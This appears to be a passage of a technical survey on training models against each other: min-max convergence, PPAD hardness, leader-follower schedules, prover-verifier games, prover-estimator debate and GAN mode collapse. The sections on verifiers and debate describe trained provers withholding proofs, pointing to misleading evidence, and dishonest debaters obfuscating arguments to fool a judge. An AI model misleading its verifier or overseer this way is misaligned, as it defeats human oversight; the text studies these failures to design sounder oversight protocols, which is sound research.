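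### Where gradient methods settle

In *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) studied which stationary points attract gradient descent-ascent and its optimistic variant when steps are small. A local Nash equilibrium is stable under gradient descent-ascent if the dynamics near it are not purely rotational in any direction. Every point that is stable under gradient descent-ascent is also stable under the optimistic method. Neither statement holds in reverse. The table shows five games with a stationary point at $(0,0)$.

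| Objective | Could $x$ gain alone? | Could $y$ gain alone? | Gradient descent-ascent | Optimistic method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\tfrac12x^2+xy-\tfrac12y^2$ | No | No | Converges | Converges |
| $xy$ | No | No | Spirals outward | Converges |
| $-\tfrac12x^2+3xy-y^2$ | Yes | No | Converges | Converges |
| $x^2+3xy+\tfrac12y^2$ | No | Yes | Converges | Converges |
| $\tfrac12x^2+4xy+\tfrac12y^2$ | No | Yes | Spirals outward | Converges |

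In the last game, $y$ is at the *minimum* of its own payoff. Plain gradient steps move away from that point, but the optimistic correction makes it attracting.

The optimistic method may still be the better choice in practice. Daskalakis and Panageas built a game with ten parameters and a local Nash equilibrium at the origin. The optimistic method reached that equilibrium from 87% of 10,000 random starting points, and gradient descent-ascent reached it from 79.3%.

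Gradient descent-ascent can converge to a point that is not local minimax with either player as leader. This happens, for example, when the objectives of the third and fourth games in the table are added, with each game keeping its own pair of parameters. Gradient descent-ascent converges to the origin of the combined game, where $x$ could gain by changing one of its parameters and $y$ by changing one of its own. Jin and colleagues proved that such cases disappear, apart from degenerate points, if $y$ learns sufficiently faster than $x$. According to *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2020), gradient methods often fail to reach local minimax points that are degenerate, meaning that $f$ has no curvature in some direction of $y$.

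In general-sum games, gradient training can also miss equilibria that do exist. For example, let player $x$ minimize $\tfrac12x^2+2xy$ and player $y$ minimize $\tfrac12y^2+2xy$. The point $(0,0)$ is a strict Nash equilibrium because either player's loss rises if it alone moves. But if $x$ rises slightly, gradient descent lowers $y$, which then raises $x$ further. The difference $x-y$ grows by a factor of $1+\eta$ per step, and almost every run moves away. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry proved in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) that gradient-based players almost surely avoid all equilibria of this type, with exact or noisy gradients. In their simulations of linear-quadratic games, a standard benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning, policy-gradient players avoided the global Nash equilibrium in many cases.

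### Attractors that contain no solution

Training may also fail to settle at any point. Adding a small term to the $xy$ game is enough to cause this:

$$f(x,y)=xy+\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\right)$$

With infinitely small steps, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=2\varepsilon\,y^2(1-y^2)$$

Near the origin, which is the only stationary point, $y^2$ is below 1 and the parameters move outward. Far from it, $y^2$ is above 1 for most of each turn around the origin, and they move inward. For small $\varepsilon$, they settle into a loop about 1.15 from the origin.

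Hsieh and colleagues also found attracting loops in almost bilinear games. They showed that a broad class of methods follows the same underlying differential equation. An attractor of that equation also attracts the methods, with probability as close to 1 as desired, even if the attractor contains no stationary point. Switching from gradient descent-ascent to extragradient does not prevent this if the step sizes shrink during training, because the inward pull of extragradient's trial step shrinks too.

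A single loss that rises without limit in every direction must have a minimum, but *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) shows that this condition is not enough to rule out such loops with two players. The paper constructs a game whose losses meet the condition but whose only stationary point is a strict maximum, where a reasonable method should not stop.

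Adding a good solution does not necessarily help training converge, because the same paper also constructs games that differ only inside a tiny ball around a strict minimum. In the looping example, we could change $f$ only within 0.1 of the origin so that the origin becomes an attracting equilibrium. A run that starts at distance 0.5 never enters the changed region, so it follows the same gradients as before and ends in the same loop.

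Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, found that the shape of a game's solution set can obstruct training. Their game has a quadratic objective and three parameters per player, each between 0 and 1. Its stationary points form a closed loop of six edges, plus one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic training rule can leave all these points fixed and also bring every starting point uniformly close to them. The reason is similar to why one cannot press a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it if the rim stays in place.

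The theorem covers projected gradient descent-ascent, extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods, including versions with changing step sizes. It also rules out any continuous measure of progress that is zero exactly at the stationary points and falls at every step elsewhere. The obstacle remains after small changes to the game. The theorem does not apply to random or discontinuous methods, or to methods that aim for just one of the solutions. It is also not a result about computing time, since these stationary points are easy to write down.

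### PPAD and the first hardness theorem

Other researchers have studied whether any efficient algorithm, not just a gradient-based one, can find a stationary point. Their results involve PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find.

The defining problem of the class is End-of-a-Line. It is set on a directed graph in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of a path or another start. A solution must exist because the given path has to end. But the input is a pair of small circuits that compute a node's neighbors, and the graph they describe can have $2^n$ nodes, so following the path could take about $10^{30}$ steps when $n=100$.

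A problem is *PPAD-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would also solve End-of-a-Line efficiently, and *PPAD-complete* if it also belongs to PPAD. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems or proved that none exists. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum matrix game is PPAD-complete, but linear programming can compute one efficiently if the game is zero-sum.

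Zero-sum games lose this advantage when they are not convex-concave. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary point of a smooth min-max problem is PPAD-complete. Such a point always exists on a bounded convex set, because a projected gradient descent-ascent step maps the set continuously into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem such a map has a fixed point. This proof gives no efficient way to find the point.

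They also proved, without relying on any conjecture about PPAD, that an algorithm that can only query the value and gradient of $f$ at chosen points may need a number of queries exponential in the number of parameters.

Minimizing a single loss is much easier. If the loss lies between −1 and 1 and each step lowers it by at least 0.001, training can take at most 2,000 steps before it can no longer make that much progress. In a min-max problem, one player's improvements raise the objective $f$ and the other's lower it, so a path of improvements can revisit the same values of $f$ and even form a loop. The value of $f$ therefore gives little indication of how far training has come.

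The theorem had an important limitation. Its hard games use *coupled constraints*, which restrict each player's choices according to the other's current parameters. The proof uses these constraints to keep $x$ and $y$ nearly equal, a restriction that doesn't apply when two networks are trained against each other.

The proof needs this coupling because of how it hides a hard problem in the game. Take a function $F$ that encodes the problem, and let $f(x,y)=\langle F(x),\,x-y\rangle$. The gradients are

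$$\nabla_x f=F(x)+J_F(x)^\top(x-y),\qquad \nabla_y f=-F(x)$$

where $J_F$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $F$. If $x$ and $y$ are nearly equal, the extra term in $x$'s gradient almost vanishes, and a stationary point gives a solution to the hidden problem. Payoffs alone cannot easily hold the players together. In a zero-sum game, if $x$ gains by approaching $y$, then $y$ gains by moving away, as in the matching game.

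*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that coupling alone can make min-max optimization hard. With coupled constraints, the problem can be PPAD-hard even when $f$ is bilinear, a case that is easy with separate constraints. The hardness theorem therefore did not settle whether ordinary adversarial training, which has separate constraints, was hard in the same sense, and the question remained open until 2026.

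### Hardness with separate constraints

According to Soleymani and colleagues, a 2025 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues shows that finding a *symmetric* stationary point, where both players choose the same parameters, is PPAD-complete in symmetric quadratic games. The proof did not rule out an efficient algorithm for finding an asymmetric one.

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled the question in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proving that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard when each parameter can take any value from 0 to 1 regardless of the others.

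Their proof combines two hard problems in one game. The first is to assign values to the wires of a circuit so that every gate works. Each player has a block of parameters for every wire, and the distance between the two blocks encodes the wire's value. At a stationary point, either every gate works and the parameters solve the circuit problem, or some gate fails. A gate fails only when two blocks that should be far apart are nearly equal, and the game is built so that such blocks contain a solution to the second problem. Finding a stationary point therefore solves at least one of the two problems.

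Three further results followed in the same year:

- In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved an exponential lower bound on queries with separate constraints. It holds even if the algorithm can do unlimited computation between queries.
- In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic objectives with no squared terms, in which each parameter appears in at most three terms. The hardness therefore does not require a complicated formula.
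- In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, studied games with a single parameter per player. Any deterministic algorithm may need a number of queries proportional to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so each extra digit of accuracy multiplies this bound by about 3.2. In a convex-concave game, each extra digit adds only a limited number of queries.

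The October paper also proves hardness for CLS, a class inside PPAD that includes finding a stationary point of a single loss to very high accuracy. So with one parameter per player, the proof shows only that min-max problems are at least as hard as high-accuracy minimization. The results with many parameters show a gap between games and minimization, because even moderate accuracy is computationally hard to reach in those games.

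A "moderate" error still shrinks as the number of parameters $d$ grows, for example like $1/d$. Bernasconi and Castiglioni left open whether the problem stays hard when the accuracy and all other quantities are fixed and only the dimension grows. The later proofs do not answer this either. It may be the more relevant question for a developer who would accept a small, fixed amount of exploitability.

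### Are neural networks easier than the worst case?

Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem does not establish that computational hardness is why GANs are difficult to train, though they present it as a fundamental reason. The hard games in the theorem are designed to encode circuits, and a GAN trained on photographs may be very different from them. Finding the global minimum of a network's loss is also hard in the worst case, yet ordinary training works well.

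The comparison with ordinary training is imperfect, however, because gradient descent on a single loss still reaches a nearly stationary point in a reasonable number of steps, even when it misses the global minimum. The hardness theorems for games concern stationary points themselves, so games in general lack this guarantee. An argument that adversarial training converges must therefore rely on some further property of the game that makes the problem easier.

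The simplest such property is that $f$ is concave in one player's variables, $y$. If it is, and the players' constraints are separate, an algorithm can find an approximate local solution in a number of queries polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, however complicated $f$ is in $x$. This condition would hold for a discriminator that only learns the weights on a fixed set of features, but not for a deep discriminator.

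The *two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition* allows both players to be nonconvex. For some $\mu>0$ and at every point, it requires

$$\|\nabla_x f(x,y)\|^2\ge2\mu\left(f(x,y)-\min_{x'}f(x',y)\right),\qquad \|\nabla_y f(x,y)\|^2\ge2\mu\left(\max_{y'}f(x,y')-f(x,y)\right)$$

A player who could still gain a lot must therefore have a large gradient, so every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. Yang, Kiyavash and He proved in 2020 that alternating gradient descent-ascent with suitable step sizes converges geometrically under this condition. The matching game does not satisfy it, because $y$'s gradient is zero wherever the numbers are equal, even though $y$ could gain by moving.

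Under the *weak Minty condition*, there must be a point $w^*$ such that, for all parameters $w$,

$$\langle\xi(w),\,w-w^*\rangle\ge-\frac{\rho}{2}\|\xi(w)\|^2$$

With $\rho=0$, the gradient steps never point away from $w^*$. A positive $\rho$ lets them do so to a limited extent. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan proved in 2021 that a version of extragradient finds stationary points if $\rho$ is small enough relative to the smoothness of the game. These points need not be equilibria. The game $f=xy-0.05x^2$ satisfies the condition with $\rho=0.2$ and $w^*=(0,0)$, and extragradient with a step size of 0.5 converges to $w^*$, even though player $x$ could gain by moving away from it.

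*Hidden convex-concave games* most closely match how designers think about neural networks. The objective has the form $L(F(\theta),G(\phi))$, where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the players' parameters, $F$ and $G$ map them to outputs, and $L$ is convex-concave in the outputs. The original GAN objective has this form because it is linear in the generator's distribution and concave in the discriminator's outputs. The game between two language models trained on pairwise preferences also has this form because it is linear in each model's response probabilities.

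Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras proved convergence for some hidden games in which each output has its own separate parameters. In a real network, changing one weight alters the outputs for many inputs. A limited network also cannot produce every mixture of its possible outputs. The generator in Farnia and Ozdaglar's example can output a normal distribution centered at −10 or one centered at 10, but not an even mixture of the two. The game has no equilibrium, even though its objective has the right hidden form.

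Some direct evidence suggests that trained GANs fall outside the most useful of these classes. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, training settled at saddle points that the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition rules out. Nobody appears to have shown that any of these conditions holds for language models trained against each other. Checking the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition even at a single point would require knowing how much each player could gain from its best response, which for large networks is as hard to measure as exploitability itself.

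## Proofs about leader-follower training and update schedules

A developer who trains both players also chooses how often each one updates, how large its steps are, and whether its gradient accounts for the other's reaction. These choices can make one player a leader and the other a follower. In the matching game, the order in which the players commit changes the result, and in other games the update schedule determines whether training converges.

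### Update schedules

Suppose the leader chooses $x$ to minimize $f(x,y)=-x^2+3xy-\tfrac12y^2$, and the follower chooses $y$ to maximize it. The follower's best response is $y=3x$, which turns the objective into $3.5x^2$, so the leader should choose $x=0$. The resulting point $(0,0)$ is not a Nash equilibrium, because with $y$ held at 0, the leader could lower $f$ by moving $x$ in either direction.

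Equal simultaneous steps lead away from $(0,0)$, however small they are. Two remedies are to let the follower take several steps for each leader step and to give the follower a larger learning rate. Unrolling, which Metz and colleagues introduced for GANs in 2017, changes the leader's gradient instead. The leader simulates a few follower steps and differentiates through them, so its gradient includes part of the follower's reaction.

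Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, skip the simulation and use implicit differentiation. They assume that the follower is already at its best response and calculate how that response shifts when the leader moves. With one parameter per player and losses $\ell_1$ for the leader and $\ell_2$ for the follower, the leader's gradient becomes

$$\frac{d\ell_1}{dx}=\frac{\partial\ell_1}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial\ell_1}{\partial y}\left(\frac{\partial^2\ell_2}{\partial y^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2\ell_2}{\partial x\,\partial y}$$

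In the example, this equals $7x$ wherever the follower is, so the leader moves directly toward 0. The table compares the schedules, with steps of 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

| Schedule | Long-run change in distance from $(0,0)$ per round |
| --- | --- |
| Equal simultaneous steps | Grows by 8% |
| Alternating, one step each | Grows by 4% |
| Five follower steps per leader step | Shrinks by 16% |
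| Simultaneous, leader's steps cut to 0.02 | Shrinks by 2% |
| Leader unrolls five follower steps | Shrinks by 24% |
| Implicit differentiation | Shrinks by 10% |

The leader and follower cannot swap roles here. If $x$ were the follower, it would have no best response, because $-x^2$ decreases without bound as $|x|$ grows. Updating $x$ faster only makes the players diverge faster.

For zero-sum games, Fiez and colleagues proved that training with implicit differentiation can be attracted only to local Stackelberg equilibria. Near such a point, the leader's direction no longer depends on small errors in the follower's position, which removes the rotation. Plain gradient descent-ascent lacks this guarantee in general, but if each player has one parameter and the follower is at a strict local optimum, any point that attracts gradient descent-ascent is also a local Stackelberg equilibrium. Exceptions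 could exist with more parameters, but Fiez and colleagues found them hard to produce with random matrices.

The guarantee is local, and it is weaker in general-sum games, where training converges to stable points of the dynamics that may not be Stackelberg equilibria. The method also takes a lot of computation for neural networks, because the second derivative $\partial^2\ell_2/\partial y^2$ becomes a matrix with a row and a column for every follower parameter, and computing the leader's update requires solving a system of equations with that matrix.

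In a zero-sum game, a fast follower can make it unnecessary to compute the correction to the leader's gradient. At the follower's optimum, $\partial\ell_2/\partial y$ is zero. Since $\ell_1=-\ell_2$, $\partial\ell_1/\partial y$ is also zero, so the correction vanishes. In a general-sum game it usually does not, so a slow player that follows its plain gradient is not acting as a Stackelberg leader.

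### The two-time-scale theorem for GANs

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave the generator and discriminator separate learning rates, $a_n$ and $b_n$ at step $n$. Using a 1997 theorem by Borkar, they showed that training converges with probability one under these assumptions:

- The gradients change smoothly with the parameters. This excludes networks with ReLU units, a common type whose gradients jump.
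- Each player's step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, and $a_n/b_n$ goes to zero. For example, with $a_n=1/n$ and $b_n=1/n^{2/3}$, the generator's step is a tenth of the discriminator's after 1,000 updates and a hundredth after a million.
- Sampling errors in the gradients average zero and have bounded variance.
- If the generator stood still, the discriminator would settle at a locally stable point that varies smoothly with the generator. The generator would also settle if the discriminator always stayed at that point.
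- The parameters stay bounded.

The theorem depends mainly on its fourth assumption, that each half of the training problem is stable. Given that stability, the theorem shows that the two halves can run at the same time. Heusel and colleagues suggest enforcing the assumption with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

They describe the limit as a local Nash equilibrium, but these assumptions do not guarantee one. With $x$ as the slow player, the game $f=-x^2+3xy-\tfrac12y^2$ satisfies all the assumptions, yet training converges to $(0,0)$, a local minimax point that is not a local Nash equilibrium.

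Separate learning rates improved image quality on every dataset that Heusel and colleagues tested. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that an image classifier computes for real and generated images; lower scores are better. For a standard convolutional GAN, the best score fell from 21.4 to 12.5 on celebrity faces and from 70.4 to 57.5 on bedrooms, but only from 37.7 to 36.9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With equal rates, all runs on faces and bedrooms eventually diverged.

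These results support the theorem less than they seem to. In the convolutional GANs, the generator's learning rate was 5 to 50 times the discriminator's, although the theorem requires the discriminator to be faster. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate does not directly measure how much one player disturbs the other. That may be true, but then a developer cannot use the theorem to decide which rate to raise. Tuning two rates also gives more chances to find a good setting than tuning one.

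The experiments with Wasserstein GANs fit the theory better. The discriminator's learning rate was three times the generator's, and the score on bedroom images improved from 20.5 to 9.5. The baseline was already a leader-follower schedule, with five discriminator steps per generator step, so the experiments compared two ways of favoring the discriminator.

### Why a verifier should commit first

Prover-verifier games are general-sum, and the order in which the players commit to strategies determines whether an equilibrium is desirable. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn the question.

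| Order | Does equilibrium guarantee a complete and sound verifier? | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question (two versions) | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, then see the question | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then verifier, then both see the question | No | The prover withholds information |
| Verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy (four versions) | No | The verifier has no need for a proof |

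When the verifier leads, it can commit to accepting only valid proofs. The prover then does best by supplying a valid proof whenever one exists. Any other rule leaves the verifier with some errors, so this rule is its best commitment.

A leading prover has the opposite incentive. Suppose half of all statements are true. The prover can attach a valid proof to a true statement or send a blank message. Its loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the verifier answers yes. The verifier sees only the message and responds as well as it can.

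| Share of true statements that the prover proves | Verifier accepts a blank with probability | Prover's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Half | 1/3 | 0.82 |
| All | 0 | Infinite |

Each proof the prover sends makes the remaining blanks stronger evidence that a statement is false, so the prover loses more on false statements than it gains on true ones. A prover that accounts for this effect sends only blanks. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

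They proved that the outcome of gradient descent in a game of this kind depends on whether the prover's gradient includes the verifier's reaction. If the gradient treats the verifier as fixed, training converges to the reliable protocol. At the halfway point in the table, for example, replacing a blank with a proof raises the chance of acceptance from 1/3 to 1, so the prover sends more proofs. If the gradient includes the verifier's reaction, training converges to the prover sending blanks.

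The verifier adapts quickly to the prover in both cases. The proof of the good outcome requires the verifier to learn much faster than the prover, and it also requires a regularizer that keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain. A fast verifier is therefore harmless here, but unrolling the verifier's updates or differentiating through its response, which helped in the zero-sum example, would ruin the protocol.

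In their experiments, Anil and colleagues used ordinary alternating gradient steps because the gradients needed for a true leader take a lot of computation. They therefore looked for a Nash equilibrium and then checked whether the verifier would also do well as a leader. They froze the verifier and attacked it both by training the prover further and by optimizing the messages directly.

The first task was a version of the proof-or-blank game with 16 possible messages. The verifier took five steps for each prover step, and training stopped once the verifier was perfect. It accepted every true claim and no false ones under both attacks. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover also accepted every true claim, but under attack it accepted every false one.

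In the second task, each image was a 10-by-10 grid containing a red or blue plus sign, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue. It could inspect only parts of the image, so it relied on the prover to point to where the plus was. The frozen verifier scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against optimized messages, while the cooperatively trained verifier again scored zero. When the plus was red, the prover learned to point to the most misleading part of the image.

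The second task shows that training can find a reliable verifier, but not that it converges to one. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. The schedule also favored the prover this time, giving it up to 15 steps per round when the verifier was doing well, while the verifier took one.

### Prover-estimator debate

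In prover-estimator debate, the prover is meant to be the leader. The incentive problem in Anil and colleagues' game does not affect its answers, because the judge is not a trained player. The estimator is the prover's opponent in a zero-sum game, and a human judges the last round.

The protocol addresses the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit composite number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is composite, so one of the ten claims must be false, but finding out which one may require factoring the number. In older forms of recursive debate, the honest opponent has to pick the false claim and usually fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the opponent express its uncertainty instead:

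1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the original question, the prover wins the difference if it bet in the right direction and loses it otherwise.
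4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat the process with higher stakes.
5. In the last round, a human judgment about one small piece of the argument takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

In the factoring example, the estimator can assign each of the ten subclaims a 10% chance of being false. The prover gains only if it can identify where that estimate is wrong, and it cannot locate the factor either.

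This also makes an honest prover's task harder, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on many true subclaims at once. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be *$\rho$-stable*: if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\delta$, however the errors are correlated.

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 10 of the 40 removes the majority. If someone picks those 10 at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, and the conclusion fails every time, so $\rho=4$. A proof with 60 steps, all of which must hold, has $\rho=60$.

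The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. The new definition uses each subclaim's probability on its own instead of conditional probabilities of subclaims.

For a debate of depth $d$, the corrected theorem assumes that the argument is $\rho$-stable on all but a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, and that the prover is able to answer every subclaim on all but the same fraction. Then in every $\alpha$-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader,

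$$\Pr[\text{the prover is right}]>1-5\varepsilon\qquad\text{if}\qquad \alpha<\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the most that either player could still gain. In the proof, an honest prover earns at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any estimator. But if a prover is wrong on a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, some estimator can limit its payoff to $(1-\gamma+\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$. If $\gamma$ were $5\varepsilon$ or more, the prover could gain more than $\alpha$ by becoming honest, even if the estimator is not quite optimal.

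With $\rho=4$, $d=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem guarantees more than 95% accuracy only if neither player can gain more than about 0.00004, a small tolerance in a game with payoffs of up to about 1. If the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring the average payoff that precisely takes about 160 million debates.

It is also hard to make an argument stable while keeping the estimator small. Redundant evidence makes an argument more stable, but the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about $10^{54}$ for 60. The studies in the drug example would have to be split into much smaller groups, and the resulting argument might not be as stable.

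The prover has to lead because the proof constructs the estimator for one fixed prover. The construction starts with uniform probabilities and repeatedly corrects them wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. The final estimator is not much larger than the prover, but nobody could run the procedure that builds it, because every correction requires the true answers to the subclaims. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

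Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise developers to update the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns from debates against a near-best response. Because the game is zero-sum, this is a reasonable way to approximate a leading prover without differentiating through the estimator. But their theorem starts from an equilibrium, and they assume, without proving it for neural networks, that standard training methods reach one. Researchers have only begun to test this assumption by training provers and estimators together.

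They also suggest judging the success of training by the prover's average payoff. This works only if the estimator is close to its best response, because a dishonest prover can also earn a high payoff against a weak estimator.

### Best responses in games too large to enumerate

A debater who writes a 1,000-bit message has $N=2^{1000}$ possible moves, too many for an algorithm that stores a probability for each one. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes access to a best-response oracle, a procedure that takes the opponent's past moves and returns the reply that would have done best against them. A capable language model might serve as the oracle.

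Even an exact oracle does not guarantee low regret. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 lower bound by Hazan and Koren, under which an algorithm that uses such an oracle efficiently can still have regret of order $\sqrt N$, which here is $2^{500}$. Players in fictitious play also always choose the best response to the past. If an opponent has played heads 50 times and tails 50 times, one more round reverses the best reply, and an opponent who foresees this can win every time.

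The solution is to add a random bonus to each move's past total before choosing the move with the highest sum. When the bonuses are large compared with a single payoff, one more round only slightly changes the probability of choosing each move. This method, *follow the perturbed leader*, dates from 2005 and has regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ after $T$ rounds with $N$ moves, using one oracle call per round. With $2^{1000}$ moves, reducing the regret per round to 0.1 takes about 69,000 rounds, ignoring constants. In a zero-sum game, the average strategies then approach equilibrium.

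Chen and colleagues extended the method to *internal regret*, which measures how much a player could have gained by replacing every use of one move with another move. In general-sum games, low internal regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, where no player gains by departing from the move that a shared source recommends. Their algorithm draws many sets of random bonuses in each round and combines the oracle's outputs. Its running time depends on the number of rounds but not on $N$.

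Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment inspired by this theory, using GPT-3.5 as both debaters and as the judge. The debaters argued about 100 reading-comprehension questions for up to five rounds, and only they could see the passage. To imitate the perturbed oracle, the researchers added noise to the judge's scores before showing them to the debaters, made the debaters' word choices more random, or did both. With both changes, the judge chose the correct answer more often than in the control condition ($p=0.045$, one-tailed).

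That is weak evidence after three comparisons with the control. The theory also requires a separate random bonus for every possible message, and random word choices are only a loose substitute. The experiment did not train any of the models, so it does not show whether trained debaters would converge.

Most of the $2^{1000}$ messages are nonsense, and *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) exploits this by assuming that an unknown set of $r$ moves earns more than all the others, whatever the opponent does. Its algorithm builds a list of candidates by querying the oracle for best responses, then learns to play well within that list. It achieves *swap regret* of order $\sqrt{Tr^3\ln r}$, which does not depend on $N$. Swap regret measures how much more a player could have earned by choosing a separate replacement for each move and making all the replacements at once. If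 no such set exists, the algorithm still keeps ordinary regret to about $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

The bound is useful only when $r$ is small. With 100 good moves, bringing swap regret per round down to 0.1 takes about 460 million rounds, ignoring constants. The assumption may hold when the good moves are grammatical sentences and the rest are gibberish, but whether a rebuttal is good depends on the argument it answers. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be too restrictive in some settings and have not tested the method on language models.

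### When the follower is not a best responder

An oracle returns the best response by definition, but a real follower takes a limited number of training steps. Those steps may be enough if the follower's problem is easy. In the first example of this section, five follower steps close only 41% of the gap to the best response, yet training converges.

More follower steps do not help if the follower is stuck at a local optimum. In the earlier game $f=0.2xy-\cos y$, let the leader choose $x$ between −1 and 1 and the follower choose $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. The leader's best choice, $x=0$, limits the follower to a payoff of 1. Suppose training starts at $(0,\pi)$. The leader's gradient lowers $x$ until it reaches −1, and the follower shifts only slightly, to about 2.94. The objective falls to 0.39, which looks like an improvement for the leader, but the follower's best response is about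 −3.34, with a payoff of 1.65.

Sampling creates a similar problem for language models. If a critic produces the winning rebuttal once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of producing it even once in 1,000 debates. Until it does, its rewards carry no information about the rebuttal, and the prover learns that the flawed argument works.

A developer can freeze the leader and train the follower for longer, much as Anil and colleagues did with their prover, but whether the follower finds a better response depends on where it starts. In the cosine game, a new follower that starts at −3 finds the better response, while one that continues from 2.94 never does.

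## Experiments on how generative adversarial networks fail in training

Researchers have run more experiments on GANs than on any other networks trained against each other by gradient steps. Most of the work below dates from 2016 to 2020, when GANs were at the forefront of image generation, but *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training.

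A GAN can fail because of how the two players' updates interact, or because of its loss, its training data or the size of its networks. The first problem could also arise between debaters, or between a prover and a verifier, but the others depend on details specific to GANs. To separate these causes, an experiment has to change one factor and hold the rest fixed.

### Mode hopping on a ring of clusters

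In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained a small GAN on points from eight tight clusters evenly spaced around a circle. The generator put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and kept rotating through the clusters without settling.

The generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to output only the point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Each generator step therefore partially collapses the generator's output toward that point. The discriminator then learns to reject it, another point gets the highest rating, and the generator moves there. Metz and colleagues compare this to the cycling in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies.

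To find out why the generator failed to cover all eight clusters in the data, "Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" kept the networks, data and loss the same but unrolled 10 discriminator updates in the generator's gradient. The generator soon covered all eight clusters and kept covering them, so the networks were large enough for the task and the failure came from the updates. The mechanism isn't specific to GANs, since it needs only a player whose best response is a single move and an opponent that adapts to it.

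Training the generator against several recent discriminators at once did not visibly help. Spacing those discriminators further apart in time made training less stable. Metz and colleagues suspect that each old discriminator was accurate only near the samples it had trained on, so the generator could exploit that discriminator's errors elsewhere.

Changing the learning rates alone can change the outcome of training. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) recounts a 2018 analysis of a one-layer GAN. When the data have many dimensions, this GAN's training can be described exactly. Depending on the learning rates and the noise level, it recovers the data, oscillates, fails to learn or suffers mode collapse, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

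### Mode collapse from small networks or an unsuitable loss

Missing modes can also result from the sizes of the networks, so they do not always mean that the dynamics failed. Metz and colleagues also built a dataset with 1,000 modes by putting a random handwritten digit in each color channel of an image. A pretrained digit classifier then counted how many of these combinations a generator produced. Reasonably sized networks covered all of them with ordinary training. A smaller GAN produced an average of 628 modes when the discriminator was half the generator's size, and only 31 when it was a quarter of the generator's size.

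The effects of discriminator capacity and training dynamics are hard to separate completely. Unrolling 10 discriminator steps raised the average number of modes generated from 31 to 327 with the smaller discriminator, and from 628 to 817 with the larger one. Metz and colleagues think that unrolling in effect gives a weak discriminator more capacity.

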